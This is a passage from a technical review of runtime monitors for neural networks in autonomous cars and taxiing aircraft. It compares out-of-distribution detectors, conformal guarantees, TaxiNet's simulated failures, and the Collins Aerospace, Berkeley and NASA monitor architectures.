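The test also did not include a backup controller. The simulation stopped at the alarm, so the results show that the monitor detected the rain, but not whether the car could still have avoided the crash. With ten samples, the autoencoder monitor had an average delay of 0.93 seconds. A car at 95 km/h covers about 25 m in that time, a quarter of the initial distance. Since the rain increases gradually, the distance estimate may still be fairly accurate for part of the delay.

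### Computing time

On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the perception network took a median of 3.9 ms per picture, the deep SVDD monitor 2.2 ms, and the autoencoder monitor with ten samples 37 ms. The autoencoder took nearly ten times as long as the perception network, so only deep SVDD fits Cai and Koutsoukos's description of the monitors' run times as similar to those of the networks they check. The autoencoder's run time grows in proportion to the number of samples. With 20 samples it took 75 ms, so on the same computer it could not have kept up with the braking system, which received a new picture every 50 ms.

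DARPA's target for monitoring overhead, which fell from 50% to 10%, applied to the resources of the whole system, so comparing a monitor with one network does not show whether it met the target. For the autoencoder with ten samples to add only 10%, the vehicle's other software would have to use about 370 ms of similar processing per picture, enough at 20 pictures a second to keep more than seven such computers fully busy. For Deep SVDD, the figure is only 22 ms, which is plausible for a vehicle that also runs planning and mapping software.

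### Other ways to score a picture

Because the conformal method works with any score, most later designs kept the p-values and changed what the score measures.

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor designed to also identify the cause of an alarm. If the cause were rain, for example, a vehicle could switch from its camera to radar. The monitor needs only the encoder of a β-VAE, an autoencoder with a training parameter, β, that makes each number in the compressed description more likely to respond to a single feature of the scene. The monitor selects the most informative of these numbers and measures how far their distributions are from a standard bell curve.

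In CARLA, this monitor used five of the 30 numbers for the general alarm, one for rain and one for brightness. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one figure, was 97% on three test scenes. On an unfamiliar road in ordinary weather, the general alarm went off but the rain and brightness alarms did not, correctly indicating another cause. The monitor took 74 ms on one processor core, just under the 77 ms between pictures. A deep SVDD monitor took 41 ms in the same test.

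Unlike the 2020 braking test, this one had a backup, CARLA's autopilot, which took over the steering when an alarm went off. The autopilot gets its information directly from the simulator, so it is a far better backup than a real car could have. The car moved at only 0.5 m/s, and the team set the thresholds through trial runs. In a small trial on real street pictures, the monitor flagged 65 of 70 unusual ones.

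Vanderbilt University also lists a 2021 design that uses an adversarial autoencoder, in which a competing network helps shape the compressed description during training. Another Vanderbilt design scores the picture together with the network's answer, so it can react to an implausible answer as well as an unfamiliar picture. The team reports few false alarms for this design in the simulated braking system. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) describes a monitor for networks that classify objects. It uses p-values to list every label that remains plausible. If the list contains more than one label, the monitor rejects the input and raises an alarm. An empty list may mean that the input is out-of-distribution.

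One test used airport pictures from Boeing, which owned the program's taxiing aircraft. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that the team trained a combination of an autoencoder and deep SVDD on 23,403 pictures of aeroplanes and ground vehicles and treated people as the unknown class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85. This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen unusual picture higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is well above chance but modest for a monitor that has to notice a person near a moving aircraft.

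Autoencoders reproduce fine detail poorly, even when the detail is irrelevant. Koutsoukos also describes how the team addressed this by multiplying the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that influence the network's answer. An error in the clouds then counts for less than an error on the centreline.

iDECODe, from the University of Pennsylvania and the research institute SRI, does not use reconstruction for its score. The software rotates or distorts a picture at random, and a network trained on ordinary pictures tries to work out what the change was. Larger mistakes suggest a less familiar picture. iDECODe adds up the mistakes over several random changes because an unfamiliar picture may pass one such test by luck.

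Kaur and colleagues used a standard collection of small object photographs as the ordinary data. With five changes, the area under the curve was 0.96 for pictures of house numbers but only 0.78 for photographs of other kinds of object, which look much more like the ordinary data. On sound recordings it averaged 0.60, even with 20 changes. They tested single pictures and recordings, not a moving vehicle.

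At Stanford University, Collins Aerospace's partner in the program, researchers tied the score to the network's own answer. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. If those settings also give the same answer for a new picture, the training data in effect determine the answer. If the answers differ, the network is guessing. Their method, SCOD, estimates the expected disagreement:

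Unc(x) = Tr(Fₓ Σ)

Fₓ describes how strongly small changes in each weight affect the answer for picture x, and Σ describes how much the weights can vary and still fit the training data. The trace, Tr, combines them into one number. The full matrices would be too large for a network with millions of weights, so SCOD keeps only the directions in which the training data constrain the weights most. This can only overstate the uncertainty, which is the safer error. Sharma and colleagues report detection as good as or better than earlier methods, with less computation. SCOD's score has no false alarm guarantee, but engineers could convert it to a p-value as they would any other score.

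### A less favourable test of the autoencoder

All of the scores so far apply to single pictures, so none of them can recognize a fault that shows only over time. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary picture, every frame looks normal. CODiT, a successor to iDECODe, examines 16 consecutive frames at once. As Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, explain, the software changes the order or speed of the frames, for instance by reversing or shuffling them, and a network tries to identify the change. CODiT repeats this 20 times and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, an older formula that starts from their product t:

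combined p = t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!]

Here n is the number of p-values. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined value is below the false alarm rate the engineers chose.

The CODiT team also tested Vanderbilt's monitors on simulated drives in CARLA. They trained all the monitors on drives in clear daytime weather and then used image-editing software to add fog, snow or darkness. The table gives the area under the curve as a percentage, so a score of 50 is no better than chance.

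| Condition | Vanderbilt autoencoder | β-VAE | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52 | 41 | 99.7 |
| Snow | 53 | 98 | 97 |
| Night | 51 | 96 | 98.9 |

The autoencoder that detected all 92 heavy-rain episodes in Vanderbilt's test performed close to chance here. The β-VAE did well in snow and darkness but ranked foggy scenes as slightly more ordinary than clear ones. This may be because fog removes detail, which makes an image easier to compress and reconstruct. Both monitors also performed poorly on the frozen camera.

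These figures come from a competing team, which had more reason to tune its own method than Vanderbilt's. The tests also differ. Vanderbilt, for example, counted whole episodes, while the CODiT team scored short windows of frames. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that engineers cannot assume a monitor that detects heavy rain will detect fog. It also gives some support to Fenn and colleagues' objection that monitors built with machine learning are as hard to verify as the networks they check.

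### Why successive video frames weaken the guarantee

The false alarm guarantee requires the calibration pictures and the new pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them was equally likely. Pictures drawn at random from one large collection meet this condition, but video frames do not, because frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If one has a low p-value, the next probably does too. In one normal episode of the braking test, the autoencoder could not accurately reconstruct a speed limit sign, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it.

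Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that M would keep rising even in ordinary conditions if the sequence of frames kept growing, so the SVDD monitor uses a short window. They argue that frames within such a window differ mainly by random noise and can therefore count as exchangeable. But the frames must also be exchangeable with the calibration pictures. Ten frames of the same road sign may be exchangeable with one another and still all be unusual in the same way.

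Their results suggest that the difference matters. If the p-values in a window were independent and evenly distributed, M would average 1, and the probability that log M exceeded 16 would be at most e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million per window. Yet the SVDD monitor with a threshold of 16 gave a false alarm in one of 108 normal episodes. At 140 frames each, those episodes contain only about 15,000 windows. Dependence between frames is the most likely reason. A team that set its threshold with the formula would therefore get far more false alarms than it expected.

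The autoencoder monitor has a similar problem within a single frame. Its ten p-values come from ten reconstructions of the same picture, so they tend to be high or low together. If an ordinary picture is among the 5% hardest to reconstruct, all ten p-values could be about 0.05, which would make log M about 7.7. Fewer than one ordinary picture in 2,000 would reach that level if the p-values were independent, but here about one in 20 could. The running total partly compensates by subtracting δ at each step, but engineers have to find a suitable δ by experiment.

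CODiT deals with the problem by taking only one randomly chosen window from each recorded drive, since separate drives are much closer to independent. Calibration therefore requires many drives. The team's 13 calibration drives gave only 13 windows at a time, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07. The guarantee also covers only one new window, and extending it to a whole journey would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which Kaur and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. They instead reuse the same sets and report that, in a test on real driving video, the false alarm rate matched the chosen rate on average.

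### An unusual picture need not be a dangerous one

Even a monitor that never raises a false alarm could stop a vehicle unnecessarily, as Vanderbilt's second test in CARLA shows. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 episodes in which black lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a network that steered the car directly from camera pictures. The monitor correctly flagged the pictures as unusual in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos describe how to tell unusual pictures that lead to a crash from those that don't as an open question.

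In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting novelty and monitoring safety are separate goals. They trained a small neural network on a standard simulated task, moving a cart to keep a pole upright, under one set of conditions. They then varied gravity and the length and mass of the pole. In many of these settings, the cart and pole moved very differently than in the training data, but the pole stayed upright and the cart stayed within its limits. A novelty monitor would have raised an alarm each time. Other changes, such as stronger gravity, made the controller perform worse.

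Their alternative monitor predicts where the vehicle will be over the next five steps and calculates its safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. It raises an alarm when this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. The monitor sets the allowance from its recent errors, using a method called adaptive conformal prediction:

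δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the share of steps on which the engineers will accept too small an allowance, such as 10%, and δₜ is the working value at step t. The error eₜ is 1 if the last allowance was too small and 0 if it was large enough, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Each failure lowers δₜ, which makes the next allowance larger. The method does not require exchangeability, so it works for video and for conditions unlike the training data. But its guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the allowance may be too small for some time after conditions change, when a vehicle most needs it to be large enough.

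Lin and colleagues tested this in two driving simulations. In the first, a small car drove through corridors while five of its 21 laser distance readings were missing. The monitor caught 56% of upcoming safety violations. After the team retrained the path predictor on its errors under the same fault, the monitor caught 94%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. On a race track with up to five other cars, the retrained monitor caught 98% of violations, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Retraining helps only after a vehicle has encountered the new condition, so results on the first encounter are likely to be closer to those without it.

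These false alarms are at least about collisions, so they are easier to interpret than a warning that a picture looks unusual. But the monitor requires the positions of the vehicle and every obstacle, and Lin and colleagues assume that these contain no errors.

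## Independent sensor monitors on a taxiing aircraft

A taxiing aircraft can find its position without a neural network, so engineers can check TaxiNet's position estimate without assessing the camera image it came from. Collins Aerospace made this check using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and at NASA also worked on the taxiing problem, but many of their monitors check conditions such as the time of day or dirt on the camera lens.

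Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy as an experimental prototype. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) describes, the camera sits on the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine aircraft, which taxis at 5 m/s along a runway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* adds that five of the network's 24 layers are convolutional, which means that they respond to local patterns such as edges and lines. Three later layers reduce the result to 100, then 50, then 10 numbers. From these the network computes the cross-track error p in metres and the heading error θ in degrees, and a one-line formula gives the steering angle φ:

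φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 m to one side of the centreline and points 10° away from it, the formula gives −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1, so the aircraft steers back at about 8°. The aircraft stops turning only when its estimated position is on the line, so if the network's estimates are always 2 m too far left, the aircraft settles 2 m to the right. Boeing required the system to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

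Noise can also cause a failure. *SAVER* tested an aircraft that started 5 m off the line, with random noise in every pixel of the camera image. After 100 m of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 m of the line was still below 90%.

### TaxiNet's failures in simulation

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails, a method called falsification. They used VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that generates test scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records how close each one comes to breaking a requirement. Boeing, whose staff co-wrote the study, at first gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance what those images left out.

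The tests ran in X-Plane, a flight simulator. For each run, the software chose the weather, a time between 6 am and 6 pm, a starting position up to 8 m from the centreline, and a heading up to 30° off the centreline's direction. The aircraft then taxied for 30 seconds. It passed if it came within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stayed there. The aircraft passed in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

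Fremont and colleagues found three main causes:

- In the early morning the light was too dim, and the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- About 1,450 m along the runway, another runway crosses it and hides the markings. Here the aircraft veered off completely.
- On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

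They also reran the failed cases using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the network, not the steering formula, had caused the failures.

Aircraft seldom start to taxi 8 m off the line or at an angle of 30°, so these percentages are not estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail in service. But dim light, shadows and runway intersections are common at airports.

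The team then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

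Retraining removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. The extra images improved results at the intersection, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, but worsened them on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the network from the second row of the table with 20% more images, all from the intersection, and its pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. When the same number of extra images came from all conditions instead, the pass rate rose from 82% to 85%.

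Fixing known failures one at a time can therefore create new ones, and even the best version failed 14% of its runs. Fremont and colleagues call that rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

### Three position estimates and a selector

The Collins Aerospace architecture leaves the network's faults in place and limits their consequences. It follows the Simplex pattern, with three monitors that each estimate the cross-track error using conventional software. Cofer lists them in order of preference:

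| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's velocity, as measured by satellite navigation | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline in the camera picture by detecting edges and patterns | If GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error |
| Inertial | Adds up measurements of acceleration | If both of the others are unavailable |

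A component called the monitor selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. It needs to do this because two of the estimates get worse with time. A sideways error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity makes the position estimate wrong by 0.5 m after ten seconds and by 3 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in an inertial sensor also produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds, but the error reaches 18 m after a minute because it grows with the square of the time.

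The computer-vision monitor does not drift because it measures the distance to the line afresh in each image. Cofer's design therefore uses it to reset the GPS estimate, and starts the inertial estimate from the best value available from the other two monitors. The inertial monitor can bridge a gap of a few seconds, such as when the aircraft crosses worn paint without a satellite signal.

The three monitors are not fully independent. A wrong reset from the vision monitor would carry over into the GPS estimate and from there into the inertial one. The vision monitor also appears to use the same camera as the neural network, so a dirty lens could affect both. Edge detection and the network would not necessarily make the same mistake, though.

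### When to slow down and when to stop

The chosen estimate goes to the contingency manager, which issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It bases the command on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. It predicts the stopping point using braking performance data and a runway database.

The sideways drift during braking is roughly the stopping distance multiplied by the sine of the heading error:

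drift = (v² / 2a) × sin θ

An aircraft with a heading error of 5° that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s and drifts about 2.2 m sideways. Halving the speed to 5 m/s cuts the stopping distance to 6.25 m and the drift to about 0.5 m, a quarter of what they were.

Suppose the aircraft must never be more than 5 m from the centreline and the position estimate could be wrong by 0.5 m. At 10 m/s, the contingency manager must command a halt by the time the estimated offset reaches 2.3 m. At 5 m/s, it can wait until 4 m. An aircraft that has slowed down can therefore stray further before it has to stop, which gives the network more time to correct its course. Cofer gives this as one reason for the command to slow down. The other is that the monitors' uncertainty may fall in the meantime, for instance when the centreline comes back into view.

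The manager must, however, command "slow" while a full stop would still be safe, because slowing down and then stopping uses as much room as stopping at once. Braking from 10 to 5 m/s takes 18.75 m, and if the heading error stays at 5°, the aircraft drifts 1.6 m on the way. In the example, an aircraft that begins to slow at an offset of 3 m would end up beyond the limit, once the uncertainty is included, unless the network steers it back. A half-second delay in the brakes would add another 0.4 m of drift at 10 m/s.

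A fourth monitor, the confidence monitor, checks whether the current picture resembles the training data, as Vanderbilt's monitors do. It helps decide when the aircraft can resume after a slow or halt command, but does not stop the aircraft itself. This role suits a component whose error rate is hard to guarantee, because a false alarm only prolongs an existing stop, and if the monitor wrongly approves a picture, the position monitors can still intervene.

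### Which parts have a proof

Collins Aerospace and its partners synthesised the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, meaning that software tools generated each program together with a proof that it meets its specification. These two components decide whether to intervene, and both are small enough for this method.

The team also modelled the whole architecture in AADL, a language for describing the components of an embedded system and their connections. The model included contracts, which state what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A tool called AGREE checked whether the guarantees together imply the required behaviour of the system. Another tool, Resolute, used the same model to build an assurance case, which the team exported to AdvoCATE, the assurance-case tool of the NASA and SGT researchers.

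The proof can show that the selector picks the position estimate with the highest reported confidence, but not that the estimate is accurate. If the GPS monitor reports too much confidence, the selector can work as specified and still choose a wrong position. Cofer describes the algorithms in the monitors as "verified (or verifiable)", which suggests that the team had not yet verified all of them.

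### Simulator runs with badly trained networks

To test the architecture, the Collins team needed a network that would fail, so they trained one on morning images only and ran it at a simulated time of 4 pm. They first ran it without the monitors, to represent unsafe or unexpected behaviour. In the second run, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In another test, run at noon, the team used a network trained only on afternoon images. The contingency manager gave slow and halt commands based on the predicted cross-track error, and again kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace identifies the platform as Boeing's Deep Taxi and published videos of the runs.

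The position monitors don't use the time of day or the training images, so the same intervention should work for other faults that push the aircraft off the line, which is an advantage over a monitor trained to recognise unusual light. However, the demonstrations cover only a few chosen cases. Cofer names two safety requirements, keeping the aircraft on the pavement and minimizing unnecessary stops on the runway. The second matters because a monitor could meet the first by halting the aircraft every few hundred metres, but Cofer reports no false alarm rate or count of stops.

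### The live aircraft and the "eyes-closed" kernel

Boeing also provided a small real aircraft for ground tests. DARPA reports that the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered the aircraft around it. DARPA also reports that the software detected noise or an obstruction in the camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The exercise covered tasks that DARPA considers important for unmanned aircraft on airfields and carrier decks.

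DARPA does not report the speeds, distances or number of runs in the live tests, so the tests show that the software worked on a real aircraft but not how reliably. DARPA also credits Boeing's partner teams jointly, so it is unclear whether the Collins position monitors ran on the live aircraft or only in the simulator.

The response to a lost or untrustworthy view came from a method called the eyes-closed safety kernel. The kernel is the set of situations in which a vehicle could still avoid an obstacle if it lost sight of the obstacle at that moment and never saw it again. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, who worked at Berkeley with funding from DARPA's program, describe the mathematics in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020).

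Laine and colleagues treat this as a game between the vehicle and the obstacle:

V = max over the vehicle's controls, min over the obstacle's movements, of the smallest value of d up to time T

Here d measures the separation between the vehicle and the obstacle, and it becomes negative when they collide. The vehicle has to choose its whole path in advance, because it can no longer react to the obstacle. The obstacle then makes the worst possible moves against that path. If V is zero or more, the vehicle has a path that is safe whatever the obstacle does.

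It would be impractical to solve this game directly, so they split the calculation into steps:

1. Compute every position the obstacle could reach at each moment after the vehicle last saw it.
2. Mark every vehicle position that would collide with any of those.
3. Work backwards to find the starting positions from which the vehicle can avoid the whole marked region as it grows.

The computer does this in advance and stores the result as a table. During operation the vehicle only looks up its situation, which takes milliseconds. It can drive normally while well inside the kernel, and switches to the stored avoidance control when it nears the edge or loses sight of the obstacle.

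Suppose a person who can walk at 2 m/s is 30 m ahead of a taxiing aircraft when the camera fails. If the aircraft is moving at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs five seconds and 25 m to stop. By then the person could be only 20 m from where the aircraft started braking, so braking does not rule out a collision. At 5 m/s the aircraft stops after 2.5 seconds and 6.25 m, while the person can be no closer than 25 m. To be safe after a camera failure, an aircraft that can respond only by braking must therefore slow down beforehand.

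The published example uses a simulated car. The car's top speed is 4 and the obstacle's is 3, so the car can escape unless it has already collided with the obstacle or is heading for it and cannot turn away in time. A stopped aircraft cannot escape a hostile obstacle that drives into it. To count stopping as safe, as the live test did, engineers have to assume that other traffic will not hit a stationary aircraft.

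The computation also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the vehicle and the obstacle, and the guarantee holds only if the vehicle detects the loss of sight instantly. DARPA describes the method as detecting anomalous inputs itself, but Laine and colleagues explicitly leave detection to other software. The image monitors that Vanderbilt tested in simulated rain took 0.6 to 1 second on average to raise an alarm. An aircraft at 10 m/s covers 6 to 10 m in that time, so the kernel would have to include that distance as extra margin.

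### Monitors learned from simulated failures

The Collins monitors react once the aircraft begins to leave its line. Berkeley's researchers also wanted a monitor that would warn earlier, when the aircraft was about to leave its operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. Nobody had a description of that domain for TaxiNet, so in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI to learn a description from simulated failures.

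They ran 500 simulations in X-Plane and recorded conditions such as weather and time of day. This time the aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. For every moment of every run, the software looked five time steps ahead and checked the ten steps after that. If the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the ten, the software labelled the moment safe. The look-ahead gives the backup time to act, and the eight-out-of-ten rule ignores brief deviations. An algorithm used these labels to learn a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the conditions that ends in an alarm or no alarm.

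Torfah and colleagues designed the monitor not to use the camera image or the network's output, since neither is reliable when the network is failing. They also set the algorithm to allow more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This pattern matches the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand.

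Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet from its start, where a long stretch of black skid marks covers the centreline. The team therefore added skid marks to the conditions and learned a second monitor. After ten time steps on skid marks, it switched to the backup controller, which brought the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor returned control to TaxiNet once the marks ended. Such a monitor can only cover conditions that engineers have thought to include. Fremont and colleagues had tested an artificial tire mark a year earlier and dropped it from their study because its effect was negligible.

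Torfah and colleagues show example runs but give no rates of false alarms or misses. Their backup was a mock controller that imitated a human pilot, so the tests don't establish how well a real backup would recover. A real aircraft would also need reliable data on each condition. A clock can supply the time, but skid marks would have to come from an up-to-date map or another camera system, which would need its own verification. The decision tree's main advantage is that an engineer can read it and check whether its rules make sense.

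### NASA's rule-based monitor

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a 2024 paper by He and Schumann, describes a monitor that combines checks on the aircraft, the network and the surroundings. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center with a prototype that, like TaxiNet, has a camera on the right wing and estimates cross-track and heading error.

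The method first uses SYSAI, a statistical analysis tool, to learn from simulations the conditions in which the system works. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI concentrates its tests on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The results supply limits for R2U2, a runtime monitor that checks rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how long or in what order things happen. In this study R2U2 read its signals once a second. The table shows some of the rules.

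| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Aircraft position | An aircraft near the right edge must not keep pointing right for long, for example 10 seconds |
| Network output | The estimates must not stay constant for long, and must not jump |
| Steering | The aircraft must not weave or vibrate |
| Time of day | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
| Camera | Brightness and blur must stay within limits |
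| Dirt on the lens | If dirt covers a critical part of the picture, switch to the second network |
| Monitor | It must not switch back and forth too often |

The rule against constant estimates would catch a frozen camera, which the single-picture monitors in the last section could not detect. The time limit is needed because the network's training pictures were all taken at 9 am, and after about 2 pm the aircraft's shadow caused errors in its estimates. Berkeley's afternoon alarms had the same cause.

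An aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 5° drifts 4.4 m sideways in 10 seconds, so the rule in the 10-second example protects it only if "near the edge" begins well over 4 m from the edge.

He and Schumann used two trained networks and let the monitor switch between them. The first performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the picture, and the second was less sensitive to dirt. If neither was suitable, the monitor would hand control to a conventional backup. Switching keeps the aircraft moving when the Collins design would slow or stop it, but the safety case then depends on the accuracy of the statistical model. Some of the switching rules also use the network's own estimate of the cross-track error, which may itself be wrong.

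He and Schumann did all this in the X-Plane simulator and report no detection or false alarm rates for the complete monitor. In their analysis, a run failed if the cross-track error exceeded 40 feet (about 12 m). That is eight times the 1.5 m that Boeing required of TaxiNet, so their success rates are not comparable with Berkeley's.

They also added a navigation source such as GPS to improve the monitor but did not treat its measurements as verified. Collins Aerospace, by contrast, uses GPS as its preferred estimate.

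### If GPS can check the network, when is the network needed?

If the selector treats GPS as more reliable than the network, engineers could connect GPS to the steering and remove the network. Hobbs and colleagues similarly recommend against run-time assurance where a simple controller can do the job.

The GPS monitor could not work alone because it adds up velocity, which measures how far the aircraft has moved sideways but not where the centreline is. It needs a starting value and regular corrections from the vision monitor. Cofer does not explain why the monitor uses velocity instead of position, but a likely reason is that an ordinary satellite position can be wrong by several metres, while the velocity is accurate over short periods. On a carrier deck the monitor would also need the ship's motion, because GPS measures velocity relative to the ground.

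Checking also requires less accuracy than steering. In the earlier example, an estimate that is wrong by up to 2 m could still keep an aircraft within 5 m of the centreline at low speed, but not within Boeing's 1.5 m. Cofer accordingly makes the network responsible for performance and the monitors responsible for safety. But he does not compare their errors, and GPS combined with conventional vision may well be accurate enough to follow a painted line in good conditions.

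The architecture limits how much the network can help when GPS fails, for example because of jamming, which is when it might otherwise be most useful. Without GPS, the aircraft depends on the vision monitor, and if the paint is also hidden, it has only the inertial estimate, which soon becomes too uncertain. The contingency manager then has to stop the aircraft even if the network is working perfectly. The system can therefore operate only where the monitors can, and the network improves steering there without extending the area. This makes the network hard to justify on practical grounds for centreline tracking, although the task is a convenient test because engineers can measure the right answer.

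A network that detects obstacles is easier to justify because GPS gives no information about a vehicle or person on the taxiway unless they transmit their position.

A monitor can also check the network's answers against each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to landing. The network locates several known runway points in the image, each with an uncertainty, and the software uses them to compute the aircraft's position. The system uses a check adapted from satellite receivers, which compares redundant measurements and rejects those that are inconsistent. If one runway point is far from where the others imply it should be, the software can reject the result without GPS. An error that shifts all the points consistently could still pass the check.

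NASA continues to fund research on locating a taxiing aircraft by camera, including *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Boeing has also continued its work, and in early 2025 it tested an automatic taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA airfield in California. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, says the system uses machine learning and is part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on rules for such software. Boeing (2025) compares it to an autopilot, with pilots constantly monitoring the aircraft and its surroundings.

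## Predictive monitoring of a collision-avoidance network in flight

In a later demonstration for Assured Autonomy, Boeing and Collins Aerospace used a neural network to plan a route around another aircraft. This network produces a complete route, so a monitor can predict where the route leads and reject it before the aircraft starts to fly it. In the earlier taxiing demonstration, the network steered moment by moment, and the monitors intervened once the aircraft was drifting off its line.

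Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe the network in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. Its task is to keep an aircraft "well clear" of another, meaning at least a set distance away. They chose a case they say existing methods don't resolve, in which two aircraft are at the same height in uncontrolled airspace and no fixed procedure separates them.

### How the network plans a route

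Boeing trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, 20 km on each side. Each episode started with the network's aircraft and another aircraft (the intruder) flying towards the same point, so a conflict was likely. The network scored 100 points for avoiding the intruder and returning to its route, lost 10 for avoiding the intruder but not returning to its route, and lost 100 for coming within 1,000 m of the intruder. Training ran for 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flight.

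The network takes eight numbers: the speed and heading of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the point where the aircraft should rejoin its route. It outputs a command for the next second. Sending these commands directly to the aircraft's controller caused oscillations, so Boeing's software runs the network inside the simplified simulation instead. The software applies one command, calculates where both aircraft would be a second later, and repeats.

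Every 20 steps produce a waypoint with an arrival time. A plan covers 400 seconds of flight and has 20 waypoints, 19 produced this way and one from the original route. The network runs roughly 400 times, which takes less than 60 ms in total, and the existing autopilot then flies the waypoints.

The simulation limits turns to 3° per second, although the demonstration aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, can turn at 5° per second. At 60 m/s, the planned turns have a radius of at least 1,150 m, while the aircraft can turn with a radius of 690 m. With this margin, the aircraft can probably follow any plan the network produces.

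In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the aircraft avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the failure rate is too high for the network to work without a monitor. But they also found that in most failures, the aircraft started so close to the intruder that a conflict was probably inevitable. Only an earlier warning would have helped in those cases, because a monitor could not have prevented the conflict by switching to another planner.

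### Choosing between two plans

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, gives a diagram of the system, which works in six steps:

1. The test aircraft receives the intruder's position by ADS-B, a radio system through which aircraft broadcast their own satellite position.
2. A detect-and-avoid function raises an alert if the intruder is a hazard.
3. The network and a conventional backup planner each produce an avoidance plan.
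4. The monitor predicts the intruder's path, and the path that the test aircraft would fly under each plan.
5. It assesses whether each plan keeps the aircraft well clear of each other.
6. A selector chooses one of the plans, and the system sends it to the aircraft as commands.

In its simplest form, the assessment in step 5 accepts a plan if

min ‖p_own(t) − p_intruder(t)‖ ≥ D, for all t from 0 to T

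where the two p terms are the predicted positions, D is the required distance and T is the assessment horizon, which is how far ahead the monitor looks.

Suppose two aircraft are 10 km apart, flying towards each other at 60 m/s each, and must stay at least 2 km apart. If neither turns, they will break that limit after 67 seconds. The network proposes turning one aircraft by 30° at 3° per second, then holding the new heading. The monitor predicts that the aircraft will pass about 2.4 km apart and accepts the plan. If the network had proposed a turn of only 20°, the predicted distance would be 1.7 km, and the monitor would reject the plan and use the backup.

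The Collins monitor also checks the backup plan, so it can determine in advance whether the backup has a safe route. The look-ahead monitors that Miller and colleagues criticize lack this check.

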